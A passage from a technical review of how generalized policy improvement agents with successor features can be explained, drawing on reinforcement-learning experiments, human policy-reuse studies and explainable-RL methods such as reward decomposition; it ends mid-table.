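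This agent's features were easy to interpret because they were its predictions of the base tasks' rewards. Each successor feature was therefore the value of a policy on one base task. Barreto and colleagues also tried a set of base tasks that always gave the third and fourth types of object the same reward, so the agent could no longer represent a task that valued the two types differently. This reduced its returns in some cases but had no strong effect overall. The effect on explanations could be much greater, because on a task that rewards the third type and penalizes the fourth, the feature breakdown would have to treat them as equally valuable.

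### Candidates the agent never trained

Borsa and colleagues trained a network that uses task vectors to describe policies. Given any task vector, it predicts the successor features of the policy that would be best for that task. The candidates for GPI can therefore be any list of task vectors, including ones the agent was never trained on. If the only candidate is the new task's own vector, the same policy always wins, so naming it doesn't help explain the agent's actions.

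Borsa and colleagues use the example of a traveller new to a city to show why other candidates can help. The traveller can go straight to the place with the best coffee, which has features (1, 0), or to the one with the best food, which has features (0, 1). The traveller can also do some research first to find five more places that offer a mixture of the two. Suppose the traveller wants both equally, with a weight of 0.71 on each. The places with the best coffee and the best food are then worth 0.71 each, while the best mixed place is worth 1. Doing the research reduces the reward by 0.07, so the best plan is worth 0.93.

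A GPI agent with one policy for coffee and one for food would never do the research. It would ignore the mixed places whichever policy it followed afterwards, so the forecast for research is only 0.64. When Borsa and colleagues instead gave their agent five candidate vectors drawn at random, its returns soon came close to the best possible.

A listener might then hear that the policy for the weights (0.6, 0.5) won. The agent has never faced a task with those weights, and a different random draw would have produced a different winner. The policy's predicted features would be more useful to the listener, because they show that the agent expects a place with fairly good coffee and fairly good food.

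The predictions for a policy the network was not trained on also depend on which policies it was trained on. In the three-dimensional room, Borsa and colleagues first trained the network on policies close to those for the four base tasks. On new tasks, the four base policies then worked better as candidates than the new task's own policy. When the researchers sampled training policies from a wider range, the new task's policy alone did almost as well as the four base policies together. These results measure returns, and the comparison of ranges averages only three runs. They suggest that an explanation naming a policy the network was not trained on deserves more trust if the network was trained on similar ones.

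### Perfect alone, poor in comparison

*Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* contains an unusually direct test of whether forecasts are good enough to compare. The agent sees a simulated playroom as images and has 46 actions. It trains on 32 tasks, eight to find an object and 24 to place one object near another, with a reward of 1 for success. The agent learns its features and task vectors together with the successor features, and a single network makes the predictions for all 32 policies.

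The researchers then tested the agent on the same 32 tasks, but made it choose among all the policies by GPI. This ought to be easy, because the library contains the policy for each task. If that policy is optimal and the forecasts are exact, that policy wins or ties at every step. So in this test, unlike the others, we know in advance which policy should win.

The full method predicts each successor feature as probabilities over a fixed set of values and takes the average. It succeeded with GPI on both kinds of task. The researchers also tested variants that each lacked one part of the method, with three runs per variant.

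| Change to the method | Task | Current task's policy alone | GPI over all training policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a single number for each feature | Find | Perfect | Very poor |
| Let task vectors have any length | Find | Sometimes good | Worse |
| Let Q-learning adjust the task vectors | Place | Perfect in several runs | Very unstable |
| Use a separate predictor for each feature | Place | About 90% when it learned the task | About 80% |

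The first variant did every finding task perfectly when it used only the policy for that task, but did very badly when it could choose among all the policies. Similarly, in a simpler experiment with eight finding tasks, every method learned the tasks, but only the full method could also do them with GPI.

The researchers recorded success rates and not winners, but here the rates are some evidence of which policies won. The two tests differ only in that GPI also uses the other policies' forecasts. If the right policy had always had the highest forecast, the agent would have acted just as it did with that policy alone. Its failures therefore mean that other policies won and changed its actions. Success with GPI doesn't show that the right policy won, because another policy may have won and chosen the same action.

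One reason a policy can do its own task perfectly and still have forecasts this bad is that the task tests only one weighted sum of its successor features. Suppose the token-collecting agent predicts that L followed by π₁ will bring 10 red tokens and 12 blue ones, when the true numbers are 10 and 0. On π₁'s own task, blue tokens are worth nothing, so the forecast is 10, which is correct, and the agent acts perfectly. On π₂'s task, only blue tokens count, so the forecast for L followed by π₁ is 12, which beats the correct forecast of 10 for R followed by π₂. The agent takes L and can then get at most 2 blue tokens. The explanation "π₁ won" would be faithful to this computation, with a policy margin of 10, although π₁ was the wrong policy to follow.

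Another reason is that an error that raises all of one policy's forecasts equally doesn't change its choices on its own task, but can make it wrongly win a comparison with other policies.

The agent's experience also matters, because the network learns about each policy from attempts at that policy's own task. Another task may take the agent into situations that rarely came up in those attempts, where the forecasts for that policy are little more than guesses. At every step the agent picks the highest of 1,472 forecasts, one for each combination of 32 policies and 46 actions, so selection bias gives even a rare overestimate many chances to determine the action. Mistakes are especially harmful in placing tasks, because the agent has to keep holding an object while it moves and a single wrong action makes it drop the object.

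The researchers' explanation is similar to the first reason. They describe two tasks whose successor features contain errors and show that the wrong policy can have the higher forecast on the second task. They add that a long task vector can cause the same mistake by dominating the calculation. But if the successor features stay the same, lengthening the new task's vector does not change which policy wins, as in the token example. A long vector could still do harm during training, because the network takes task vectors as inputs and learns from values calculated with them. This would be consistent with the drop in the second row of the table.

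When Q-learning could adjust the task vectors, they all ended up pointing in nearly the same direction. The network distinguishes policies only by their vectors, so it had little basis for predicting different futures for different policies. Naming one of the 32 policies to explain an action would therefore tell a reader very little.

A developer could use the same test to check explanations before relying on them. The agent would repeat its training tasks with GPI, and the developer would count how often the policy for the current task won or tied. If other policies often won, either the explanations were unreliable even on familiar tasks or some policies were not yet optimal. Good results would be less conclusive, since forecasts accurate enough for the training tasks may not be for new ones.

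### How the library changes the winner

Even with perfect forecasts, an explanation can only refer to policies that are in the library. Barreto and colleagues noted in 2018 that a set of tasks can be a good basis for describing rewards without producing useful behaviour. If each base task penalized one type of object instead of rewarding it, weighted sums of the base tasks could still describe every other task. But standing still would be optimal on all the base tasks, so the agent might never learn to collect anything. Barreto and colleagues left open which policies make a good library.

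Alver and Precup proposed the independent policies described earlier, each of which collects one feature and leaves the others alone. They tested the idea on a 10-by-10 grid with red and green items. The usual library has one policy trained to collect red items and ignore green ones, and another trained to do the opposite. Alver and Precup instead gave the other colour a negative weight during training, so each policy learned to avoid it.

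The experiment compared the two libraries on 17 tasks, leaving out tasks that penalized both colours. The independent policies did well on all 17. The usual pair failed on tasks that rewarded one colour and penalized the other.

The independent policies should also give better explanations on those tasks. When the agent walks around a green item to reach a red one, the name of the usual library's red-seeking policy doesn't explain the detour. With the independent library, the winner would be a policy that seeks red and avoids green, which describes what the agent is doing.

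Alver and Precup then added as many as three more policies to the independent pair, and the returns didn't change. They didn't report which policies won the comparisons. An added policy could have won many of them, so agents with the same returns could give quite different explanations. The library of two is probably the best of these libraries for a listener, because it has the fewest names to learn and gets the same returns.

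They also tested libraries built by three methods that aim for diverse policies, including the worst-case method of Zahavy and colleagues. None of the methods consistently produced a library that did well on every task. Alver and Precup's guarantee holds only if the environment is deterministic and the agent can collect the features separately, and it covers only the total reward, regardless of how long the agent takes to earn it.

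In another of their experiments, the task changed every 500,000 steps and the agent had to work out the new task vector from its rewards. The independent pair again did better than the usual one. Just after a change, such an agent still uses weights from the previous task, so an explanation of its actions would be faithful but would describe preferences that no longer apply.

In *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) aimed to build a library that contains an optimal policy for every task vector whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Such a library is called a convex coverage set in research on agents with several objectives. They show that building the library is equivalent to learning with several objectives if each feature is treated as an objective. Their algorithm chooses which tasks to learn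 next until the set is complete, and they prove that GPI is then optimal on every task with such weights. They also prove a bound on the loss when the set is incomplete.

A complete set for the token example needs only three policies: π₁, π₂ and a policy π₃ that takes M, p and v and is optimal when red and blue tokens are worth the same. If a red token is worth 1, π₁ is optimal when a blue token is worth less than 0.375, π₂ is optimal when it is worth more than 3.5, and π₃ is optimal in between. The table shows how adding π₃ changes the explanation of the first step when the forecasts are exact.

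| Task vector | Library | First action | Winner | Forecast | Policy margin | Action margin | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | π₁, π₂ | M | π₁ | 12 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| (1, 1) | π₁, π₂, π₃ | M | π₃ | 15 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| (1, 2) | π₁, π₂ | R | π₂ | 20 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| (1, 2) | π₁, π₂, π₃ | M | π₃ | 23 | 4 | 3 | 23 |

Adding π₃ leaves the agent's behavior on the task (1, 1) unchanged but simplifies the explanation. With two policies, π₁ wins the first step and π₂ the second. With three, π₃ wins or ties at every step, so the explanation can name π₃ for the whole episode, and the forecast matches what the agent earns. On the task (1, 2), adding π₃ also corrects the agent's mistake. The choice improves while the policy margin falls from 17 to 4, so a wide policy margin does not indicate a good library.

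A complete set may need many more policies than there are features, and each policy may be best only for a narrow range of weights. It would then need a name like "the policy for 0.6 red and 0.4 blue", which is precise but harder to understand than "the red-seeking policy". The independent policies have simpler names, but an agent that is rewarded for both colours may have to switch between them often, and a listener would need a new explanation each time.

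### Weights that change from state to state

Some tasks have no fixed task vector. Alver and Precup tested one in which the agent has to collect all the items of one colour before it collects the other, so the value of an item depends on what the agent has already done. They used the option keyboard, in which a second learned function chooses the weights in each state and GPI then chooses the action. Here the function picked one of five weight vectors. With the independent policies, the agent learned faster than with the usual pair and eventually did as well as one that had learned the task directly.

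The winning policy explains only part of such a choice. Suppose the agent avoids a green item because the current weights are 0.71 for red and −0.71 for green. The explanation "the red-seeking policy won" accurately describes the GPI step, but a listener may conclude that green items are bad. The agent will actually be rewarded for collecting them later, and the negative weight only serves to make it collect items in the right order. A complete explanation would include both why the function output those weights and why the policy won under them.

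The forecast also becomes the total reward the agent would get if the current weights were the real rewards and stayed the same, rather than a prediction of reward on the actual task. The agent is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the winning forecast, since the weights may change at the next step.

In Alver and Precup's experiment, the choice of weights could be explained separately. The function that chose them was trained by Q-learning, so it estimated a value for each of the five weight vectors and normally picked the one with the highest. One could report that vector and how far its value exceeded the next highest, just as one reports the winning policy and its margin.

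The agent in *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* sets its weights by randomly selecting from its 32 training tasks and adding up the selected tasks' vectors. A network sets the probability of including each task. When the network chose the weights directly instead, the agent learned more slowly and less consistently, perhaps because the learned task vectors occupied only a small part of the space of possible weights.

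The researchers tested this agent on combinations of placing tasks, with a reward only when every part was complete. On three placing tasks, when all the methods could practise on shorter combinations first, the agent matched the others' performance with over 100 million fewer steps of experience. Without this practice, it needed more than 200 million fewer steps than the next best method. No method did well on four placing tasks. When the researchers replaced the agent's successor features with those from Borsa and colleagues' type of network, it failed to learn the new tasks at all. That network had also done poorly with GPI on the training tasks, so the earlier test was a useful warning of this failure.

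These results again measure performance, not which policy wins. An explanation of the agent's actions could list the training tasks included in the current weights, which is easier to understand than a list of 16 learned numbers. It would also have to mention the random draw, because in the same state the agent might include different tasks on another occasion, and a different policy could then win. If the agent included no tasks, all the weights would be zero and every policy would tie for every action.

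## Policy reuse as an explanation of human choices

Software can record which policy wins each time an artificial agent acts, but psychologists have to infer a person's winning policy from choices, response times and brain activity. The claim that someone chose a city because an old policy won is therefore a hypothesis about a hidden computation. It is testable because it predicts particular mistakes. People who consider only their old solutions will sometimes choose the best of those when something better is available, and which mistake they make will depend on which policy wins.

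### Choosing between two old policies

Momchil Tomov, Eric Schulz and Samuel Gershman tested this idea in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (2021). According to the review by Carvalho and colleagues, participants made two choices in a row to move through an environment. The effects of their choices stayed the same, but the weights on the features changed from task to task. Participants saw the weights before each trial and tried to earn as much as possible. After training, they faced a single trial with new weights.

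The review illustrates the design with a person who trains on two tasks. The weights on food, coffee and fun are (1, 0, 0) when the person is hungry and (0, 1, 0) when the person is groggy. The new task is to find all three together, with weights (1, 1, 1). Fun was worth nothing in training, so neither old policy seeks it, and the best route on the new task may be one that neither would take.

Participants tended to follow whichever training policy earned more on the new task, even when a third route was better. Someone planning with full knowledge would have taken the third route, while someone who simply repeated rewarded actions would have had no reason to prefer one training policy to the other. There was only one test trial, so participants couldn't learn the answer during the test, but a single choice can't show whether a person reuses policies consistently. The environment was also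 small, with only 13 states according to *NiceWebRL*, a paper on software for online experiments (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025).

### Four cities and three gems

Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, collected 120 test choices from each of 38 people while scanning their brains. On each trial, participants saw the selling prices of three types of gem and, a few seconds later, had 1.5 seconds to choose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each type of gem. The prices were the task vector, and the gem numbers were the features.

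Each of the six blocks began with 32 training trials, in which participants saw the gems and the profit after every choice. Another 16 training trials followed, mixed with 20 test trials that used new prices and gave no feedback. The gem numbers moved to different cities in each new block. The table shows profits, calculated from the published gem numbers and prices, for a block in which Sydney and Tokyo were the best cities in training.

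| Prices (triangle, square, circle) | Sydney (120, 50, 110) | Tokyo (60, 200, 20) | New York (90, 80, 190) | London (140, 150, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (1, −1, 0) | **70** | −140 | 10 | −10 |
| Training (1, −2, 0) | **20** | −340 | −70 | −160 |
| Training (−1, 1, 0) | −70 | **140** | −10 | 10 |
| Training (−2, 1, 0) | −190 | **80** | −100 | −130 |
| Test (2, −1, −1) | 80 | −100 | −90 | **90** |
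| Test (−1, 1, 1) | 40 | 160 | **180** | 50 |
| Test (1, −1, 1) | 180 | −120 | **200** | 30 |
| Test (1, 1, −1) | 60 | 240 | −20 | **250** |

The best city is Sydney or Tokyo on every training task and London or New York on every test task. Someone whose library contains only "go to Sydney" and "go to Tokyo" would earn 80, 160, 180 and 240 on the four test tasks by choosing the better of the two. A planner who knows all four cities would earn 90, 180, 200 and 250. The two strategies never choose the same city on a test trial, so each choice is evidence for one or the other, although their profits differ by only 10 or 20.

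The model of GPI in this study is narrower than the rule that artificial agents use. Choosing a city ends the trial, so each city's successor features are just its gems. With accurate successor features for all four cities, the full rule would choose London or New York, as a planner would, because it isn't limited to the base policies' own actions. The experiment tests whether people limit themselves to old solutions, so Hall-McMaster and colleagues used a version that compares only the policies that were optimal in training and takes the winning policy's own action. Knowing which policy wins is therefore enough to predict the action.

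Participants made the best choice on 82.9% of training trials. On test trials, they chose one of the two old cities 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. When they chose an old city, it was the better one 92.9% of the time. They earned an average of 147 per test trial. Random choices would have earned about 77, always choosing the better old city 165, and perfect planning 180.

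On nearly two thirds of test trials, people chose Sydney even though London offered a higher reward, which is the mistake that the winning policy predicts. This mistake is stronger evidence of policy reuse than a correct choice would be, because far fewer strategies lead to it.

However, the old cities were easy to compare. The better one led by 180, 120, 300 and 180 on the four tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well people choose between old policies that are nearly equal. People also lost little by ignoring the other two cities. As Hall-McMaster and colleagues point out, people might consider all four if the old ones were much worse.

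### Repetition, similarity and partial knowledge

People could also have returned to Sydney and Tokyo out of habit. To test this, the researchers simulated a learner that stores how well each choice worked in training but can't evaluate it at new prices. It keeps choosing the two old cities, regardless of which is better for the task. At prices of (2, −1, −1), it would often go to Tokyo and lose 100. Participants chose the better old city 92.9% of the time, which rules out simple repetition of this kind.

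Ordinary mistakes in planning don't explain the results well either. If a planner's errors were equally large for every city, and it was as likely to overestimate a city's value as to underestimate it, it would still choose the best city at least as often as the second best. But on three of the four test tasks, people chose the better old city significantly more often than any other city.

The exception was the task with prices (1, 1, −1), where people chose Tokyo 40% of the time and London 42%. About half of the participants followed GPI's predictions closely across the test tasks, and the others followed them only partly.

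A universal value function approximator is one account that predicts an even split on this task. It is a network that takes the task vector as input and learns to predict the value of each action, so it gives similar predictions for similar tasks. A person who worked this way would judge new prices by their resemblance to old ones, without comparing stored policies. Hall-McMaster and colleagues generated the network's predictions after seeing the data and found that these resembled people's choices in several respects. They suggest that people might combine this kind of generalization with policy reuse.

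A simpler strategy would be to find the highest-priced gem and choose the city that was best in training when that gem was valuable. This would match GPI on three of the test tasks.

People might also plan with incomplete knowledge. In each block, one type of gem (the circle in the table) had a price of zero in every training task, so a participant might never have learned how many circles each city had and might have left them out of the calculation.

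| Test prices | Best old city | Full planning | Planning without circles | People's most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1, −1) | Sydney | London | Sydney | Sydney |
| (−1, 1, 1) | Tokyo | New York | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| (1, −1, 1) | Sydney | New York | Sydney | Sydney |
| (1, 1, −1) | Tokyo | London | London | Tokyo and London about equally |

Planning without circles agrees with GPI on exactly the three tasks where GPI predicted people's choices. On the fourth, planning without circles favors London over Tokyo by 290 to 260. A mixture of people who ignored circles and people who reused old policies could therefore produce the whole pattern of choices. This explanation is open to doubt because the feedback included the number of circles and participants would have learned in the first block that circles mattered later, but the choices alone don't rule it out.

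After the scan, participants estimated how many gems of each type were in each city in the final block. Those who remembered the gems in the two unrewarding cities less accurately were more likely to reuse the better old policy (correlation 0.49). They may have avoided those cities because they didn't know what was there. The analysis averaged the errors over all three gems, so it doesn't show whether people had forgotten the gem that was worthless in training. Hall-McMaster and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against planning with a complete model of the environment, but not against planning with a partial model or a poor memory.

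### Evidence from brain activity

The researchers used brain scans to test whether people actually considered the old policies. They trained a classifier to recognize, from brain activity during feedback, which city a participant was looking at. They then applied it to the test trials, where it gave a probability for each city, with 25% being chance.

| Brain region | Evidence for the better old city | Lead over the truly best city, in percentage points |
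|---|---|---|
| Occipitotemporal cortex (mainly visual) | 28.07% | 4.09 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 25.85% | 1.61 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 25.40%, not reliably above chance | 0.97 |
| Medial temporal lobe | 25.17%, not reliably above chance | 0.48, not reliable |

The strongest results came from the occipitotemporal cortex. Evidence for the better old city remained there even without the trials on which the participant chose that city, so it didn't simply reflect the final choice. In the prefrontal region, the evidence disappeared under the same test.

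The timing suggests that participants recalled the old cities from memory. On training trials, activity in the visual region did not show which city was best until 3.75 seconds after the four options appeared. On test trials, it already carried information about both old cities when the options appeared. Blood flow lags neural activity by several seconds, so some of that neural activity must have started earlier, when participants had seen only the prices. Attention to previously rewarding cities may have added to the signal once the options were visible.

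Participants whose activity in the visual region showed stronger evidence for the better old city chose that city more often, with a correlation of 0.45. In the prefrontal region, the correlation was only 0.12 and not significant. These correlations are based on differences between people, so they don't establish that the activity caused the choices.

The researchers found no sign of the gem numbers in any of the four regions. This gap is significant because GPI needs those numbers to forecast what an old policy would earn at new prices. The classifier for gem numbers may have been too insensitive, since the researchers trained it on a different memory task. Participants may also have calculated the answer once and remembered it, because each test task appeared five times per block. Or they may have relied on similarities between old and new prices and never used the numbers. The scans support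 the claim that people thought of old solutions but provide no direct evidence of how people evaluated them.

Hall-McMaster and colleagues argue that the scans favor GPI over a value function approximator. On the task where choices were evenly split, the approximator should make London and Tokyo about equally active, but they found evidence in the visual region for Tokyo and not for London. However, people chose London on 42% of those trials. If the classifier couldn't detect London even though people often chose it, the lack of a signal is weak evidence that they didn't consider it.

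The average of 28% is also only slightly above the chance level of 25%. It can support a general claim about a group of people, but it can't identify the winning policy on a single trial, as a record of the computation would.

### What a single choice leaves out

Because each trial had only one choice, the experiment can't show whether people store predictions that add up features over many future steps. It also can't show whether they compare their old policies again after each step, as a GPI agent does, or choose one at the start and follow it to the end. Nor could participants combine parts of two policies, as the token-collecting agent did.

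Longer tasks can separate some of these possibilities. Ida Momennejad and colleagues studied one in 2017, which the review by Carvalho and colleagues also describes. Participants learned that one starting point led through a middle state to $10 and another led through a different middle state to $1. Then, starting from the middle states, some participants learned that the rewards at the two ends had been swapped, while others learned that each middle state now led to the other end, with the rewards unchanged. In both cases, the second starting point had become the better choice.

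A learner that relies on stored successor predictions should adapt to the change in rewards but not to the change in routes, because it never revisited the starting points and its predictions for them are out of date. People partly adapted to both changes, but did significantly better when the rewards had changed. The researchers concluded that people combine stored predictions with planning. Outdated successor features would therefore predict some errors that people make and others that they avoid by planning.

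### Solving tasks in advance

*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of why people reuse old routes. Hall-McMaster and Gershman worked on both this study and the four-cities study. The explanation, called multitask preplay, is that people use their experience of one task to work out solutions to others they might face later. For example, someone looking for a coffee shop may pass a grocery store and afterwards imagine how to get there.

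The algorithm replays a past journey and picks other goals the agent could have reached along the way. It uses a model of the environment to simulate going to each of those goals, and learns from the simulation much as it would from real experience. If one of the goals later becomes the task, the agent can look up what to do without planning.

The researchers tested this with mazes in which people learned to collect certain objects and then had to collect a different one near a familiar route. Each experiment had 100 participants. In the first, people reused part of a familiar route 62.4% of the time, and they made their first move faster when they did. In the second, a shortcut opened before the test. People still reused the old route 62.8% of the time, even though the route that overlapped with it took 61 steps and the shortcut took 55.

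In the second experiment, an agent with successor features reached the new object in only 7.65% of attempts. Its features encoded which objects were nearby, so it could predict which familiar route passed close to the new object. But it had little experience of leaving that route, and reaching the object from there required planning, which the method doesn't do. Naming the winning policy could explain why a person set off along a familiar route, but not how the person got from there to the new object.

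Preplay would also change the explanation of the first part of the journey. Suppose someone walks most of the way to an old object and then turns off to collect a new one. Under GPI, we might say the policy for the old object won at first, whereas under preplay the person has been following a policy for the new object all along. The two routes overlap because the simulations started from places on the old route.

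The accounts make different predictions about the turning point. If people reuse the old route and only then plan the rest, they should need time to think when they reach the turning point. The researchers tested this by starting people either there or in an unfamiliar part of the maze, with equally long routes to the goal. People responded faster at the turning point, even when they hadn't known during training which object they would have to collect. In another experiment, people started faster from a point along a familiar route than from an unfamiliar place, although the goal was 56 steps from the familiar point and 44 from the unfamiliar one. These results fit preplay, but people may also respond faster in familiar surroundings for other reasons.

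Preplay overestimated how often people reuse routes. In the shortcut experiment, people reused the old route 62.8% of the time, while preplay reused it 99.5% of the time. Depth-first search, a planning method that follows one possible path as far as it can before trying another, was closer at 39.0%. Carvalho and colleagues still prefer preplay because the planning methods don't explain why people respond faster on reused routes. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that each experiment might have its own alternative explanation, such as people avoiding unfamiliar paths because they seem risky.

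People showed a similar pattern in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where they could see only their immediate surroundings during the test. They reused familiar routes about 67% of the time, whether or not they had known the test object in advance. The agent with successor features never reached the object.

GPI could still explain the choices between cities despite these failures. The new tasks there changed the prices of gems people had already seen, so old experience was enough to forecast what each familiar choice would earn. In the mazes, people had to reach an object that none of their training routes led to. Policy reuse may explain how people respond when familiar outcomes change in value, but reaching a new goal also requires planning or simulation.

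### Reusing part of a solution

People can also transfer less than a whole policy. In *Entorhinal Cortex Signals Dimensions of Past Experience That Can Be Generalized*, Hall-McMaster, Wittkuhn and colleagues had 40 people plan trips around a zoo. Each animal ate a food pellet with a particular shape and texture, and participants had to work out which pellets they would need for the next four animals. They first learned the order of the animals in one section of the zoo, then planned trips in another section with different animals, whose order they didn't know.

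The researchers had kept the order of either the shapes or the textures the same in both sections without telling participants. Participants were about 7.7 percentage points more accurate when they could reuse the old order. They couldn't have done this by repeating an old trip, because the animals were different and the shapes and textures came in new combinations. They must have separated the useful part of their knowledge from the rest. The experiment didn't test GPI, but it shows a kind of transfer that a library of complete policies wouldn't capture. In such cases, naming one old policy as the reason for a choice would credit the whole policy when the person had used only part of it.

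In their study of the four cities, Hall-McMaster and colleagues suggest how a longer task could distinguish policy reuse from planning with partial knowledge. After people had learned a route, researchers could ask them what was at each place along it. A planner who knew that part of the environment should be able to answer, while someone who had stored only successor features would know roughly what the whole route provided but not where each item was.

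## How explanations of this kind have been tested

No published study seems to give people the winning policy as an explanation of a GPI agent's action, or to check such explanations by intervening on the agent. Tests like these are uncommon for other methods too. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews research up to 2024 and counts 238 papers directly about explaining reinforcement-learning agents. Only 55 include a user study, and only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

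The closest evidence comes from other methods that explain an action by what the agent predicts will happen after it. They differ from GPI mainly in the policy they assume the agent will follow afterwards, and that assumption causes some of their failures.

### Reward decomposition

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split the reward into types that a person can understand, such as fuel costs and crash penalties. The agent learns a separate action value for each type, and these values add up to the ordinary action value. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the researchers subtract the second action's values from the first's, type by type. The feature breakdown in GPI works the same way, with each weighted feature as a type of reward.

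A full list of differences is hard to take in when there are many types. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. Suppose a commuting agent prefers one street to another. It predicts advantages of 5 in food, 4 in coffee and 1 in scenery, and disadvantages of 6 in distance and 1 in noise. The disadvantages total 7, which food and coffee together outweigh but food alone does not. A second calculation finds the fewest disadvantages that make both food and coffee necessary. Distance is enough, because 6 is more than the 5 from food. The short explanation is that food and coffee outweigh distance. The same calculation would shorten the breakdown of a GPI agent's action margin.

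The separate values make sense together only if they all describe the same future. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, learns the best possible value for each type as if only that type gave reward, then adds these values. In the token example, the sums would be 12 for L, 17 for M and 13 for R. These equal the upper limits from Nemecek and Parr's method, and no policy can achieve any of them.

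Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this architecture in a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. In the cell below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended instead of stepping up to take the treasure. Its separate values showed that it predicted it could still get both the treasure and some gold after hitting the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode. The treasure and gold predictions assumed different policies, and the agent could follow only one. GPI avoids this mistake because each of its predictions adds up the features of a single base policy.

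The researchers' own method updates every type on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that, when the agent stores its values in a table, the separate values converge to the correct ones for the optimal policy. A neural-network version came very close to the true values, which the researchers could calculate because the grid was small.

In a simulated moon landing, the explanations revealed two problems that were not visible in the totals. Near the landing pad, the agent's preferences depended almost entirely on extra rewards that designers had added to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The agent with the hybrid architecture also predicted large positive totals for rewards that could only be negative, which the researchers traced to the way the training software amplified small early errors. A developer could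 check successor features for similarly impossible values, such as a negative number of tokens. But these were case studies by the method's inventors, so they provide little evidence of what other people would learn from the explanations.

### What non-experts learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition with 124 people, none of whom were computer science majors or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four quadrants to attack. One group saw bars showing the agent's predictions for six types of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

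At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's choice, then saw the choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither kind of explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When the researchers combined the groups, however, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086).

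The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied greatly between decision points and did not improve over the session. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group could do as badly as random guessing or worse. At three other points, people given both explanations predicted worst and people given neither predicted best. Those given both also accounted for 63% of timeouts. A person might likewise learn that a GPI agent compares old policies and still be unable to predict its next action.

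The study also accidentally tested predictions that assume the wrong policy. While exploring during training, the agent sometimes attacked friendly units at random, and its learning method estimated values as if these attacks would continue. The agent stopped exploring after training, but the bars still showed large penalties for damaging friends. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed this out, all of whom had seen the bars. About half of the participants had seen them, so most people who could have noticed the problem did not mention it.

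A GPI forecast assumes that the agent will keep following the winning policy. The explanation needs to state this assumption because readers could easily miss it.

### Embedded self-predictions

Predictions can also fail to explain a choice because the agent never used them to make it. Lin, Lam and Fern prevent this in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* by computing each action's value from the predictions. Their agent predicts the discounted total of each human-readable feature, such as future damage to a base, assuming it keeps following its own policy. A second network, the combining function, turns these totals into an action value, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

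The predictions and the policy depend on each other, so the agent learns both together. At each step it moves the action value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It moves the predictions towards the features it observed plus its discounted predictions for the same next action. Lin, Lam and Fern prove that a tabular version converges to the optimal policy and nearly correct predictions if the features contain enough information.

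With neural networks, the agent did as well as standard agents at balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. With 17 features, it also won nearly all its games of Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built. They checked the predictions by simulating the agent's policy from a set of test states, and the errors were small by the end of training.

Because the combining function can be non-linear, the researchers need another way to divide a preference among the features. They move in a straight line from the predictions for the rejected action to those for the chosen one, and average each feature's effect on the value along the way. Suppose an agent values a meal by multiplying quantity by quality, and compares a meal with quantity 1 and quality 2 to one with quantity 3 and quality 4. The value rises from 2 to 12. Average quality along the line is 3, so the increase of 2 in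 quantity contributes 2 × 3 = 6. Average quantity is 2, so the increase of 2 in quality contributes 2 × 2 = 4. The contributions add up to the difference of 10, and the agent can select a minimal sufficient explanation from them. If the combining function is a weighted sum, as in GPI, the averages are the weights.

One of the two flaws these explanations revealed was that the agent had not learned how important the left boundary of the track was. When the cart was near the right end, the agent sensibly pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. When the researchers put the cart near the left end instead, the agent still pushed left, although this would take the cart off the track. The minimal explanation for that push cited the angle of the pole.

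In Tug of War, the agent failed to defend its lower base against a large attack and lost. It had predicted that a stronger defence would help, but that damaging the enemy in the upper lane would help more. The researchers found that its training opponent had probably never beaten it with such an attack. They suggest training against more varied opponents and leave user studies to future work.

Both methods choose actions using predictions, but the predictions describe different futures. For M in the token example, an accurate self-prediction would be 7 red tokens and 8 blue ones, which is what the agent will actually collect. GPI uses a forecast of (8, 4), which assumes that the agent will follow π₁ after M. A speaker could use GPI's forecast to explain the choice and the self-prediction to say what will probably happen.

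A change in the rewards can also make self-predictions wrong, because they describe the agent's policy for one task. The successor features of stored policies do not have this problem.

### When the predicted features arrive

A successor feature is a total, so it doesn't show when each part will arrive. Two recent methods make separate predictions for each step, and both allow comparisons between actions. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) has the agent predict each of its next N rewards. Ruggeri and Russo (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict other outcomes too, and their method can learn about actions that the agent would not normally take.

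Applying this to GPI would show where the agent departs from its forecast. The table compares the forecast for M followed by π₁ with the tokens the agent collects.

| Step | Forecast (red, blue) | Collected (red, blue) |
|---|---|---|
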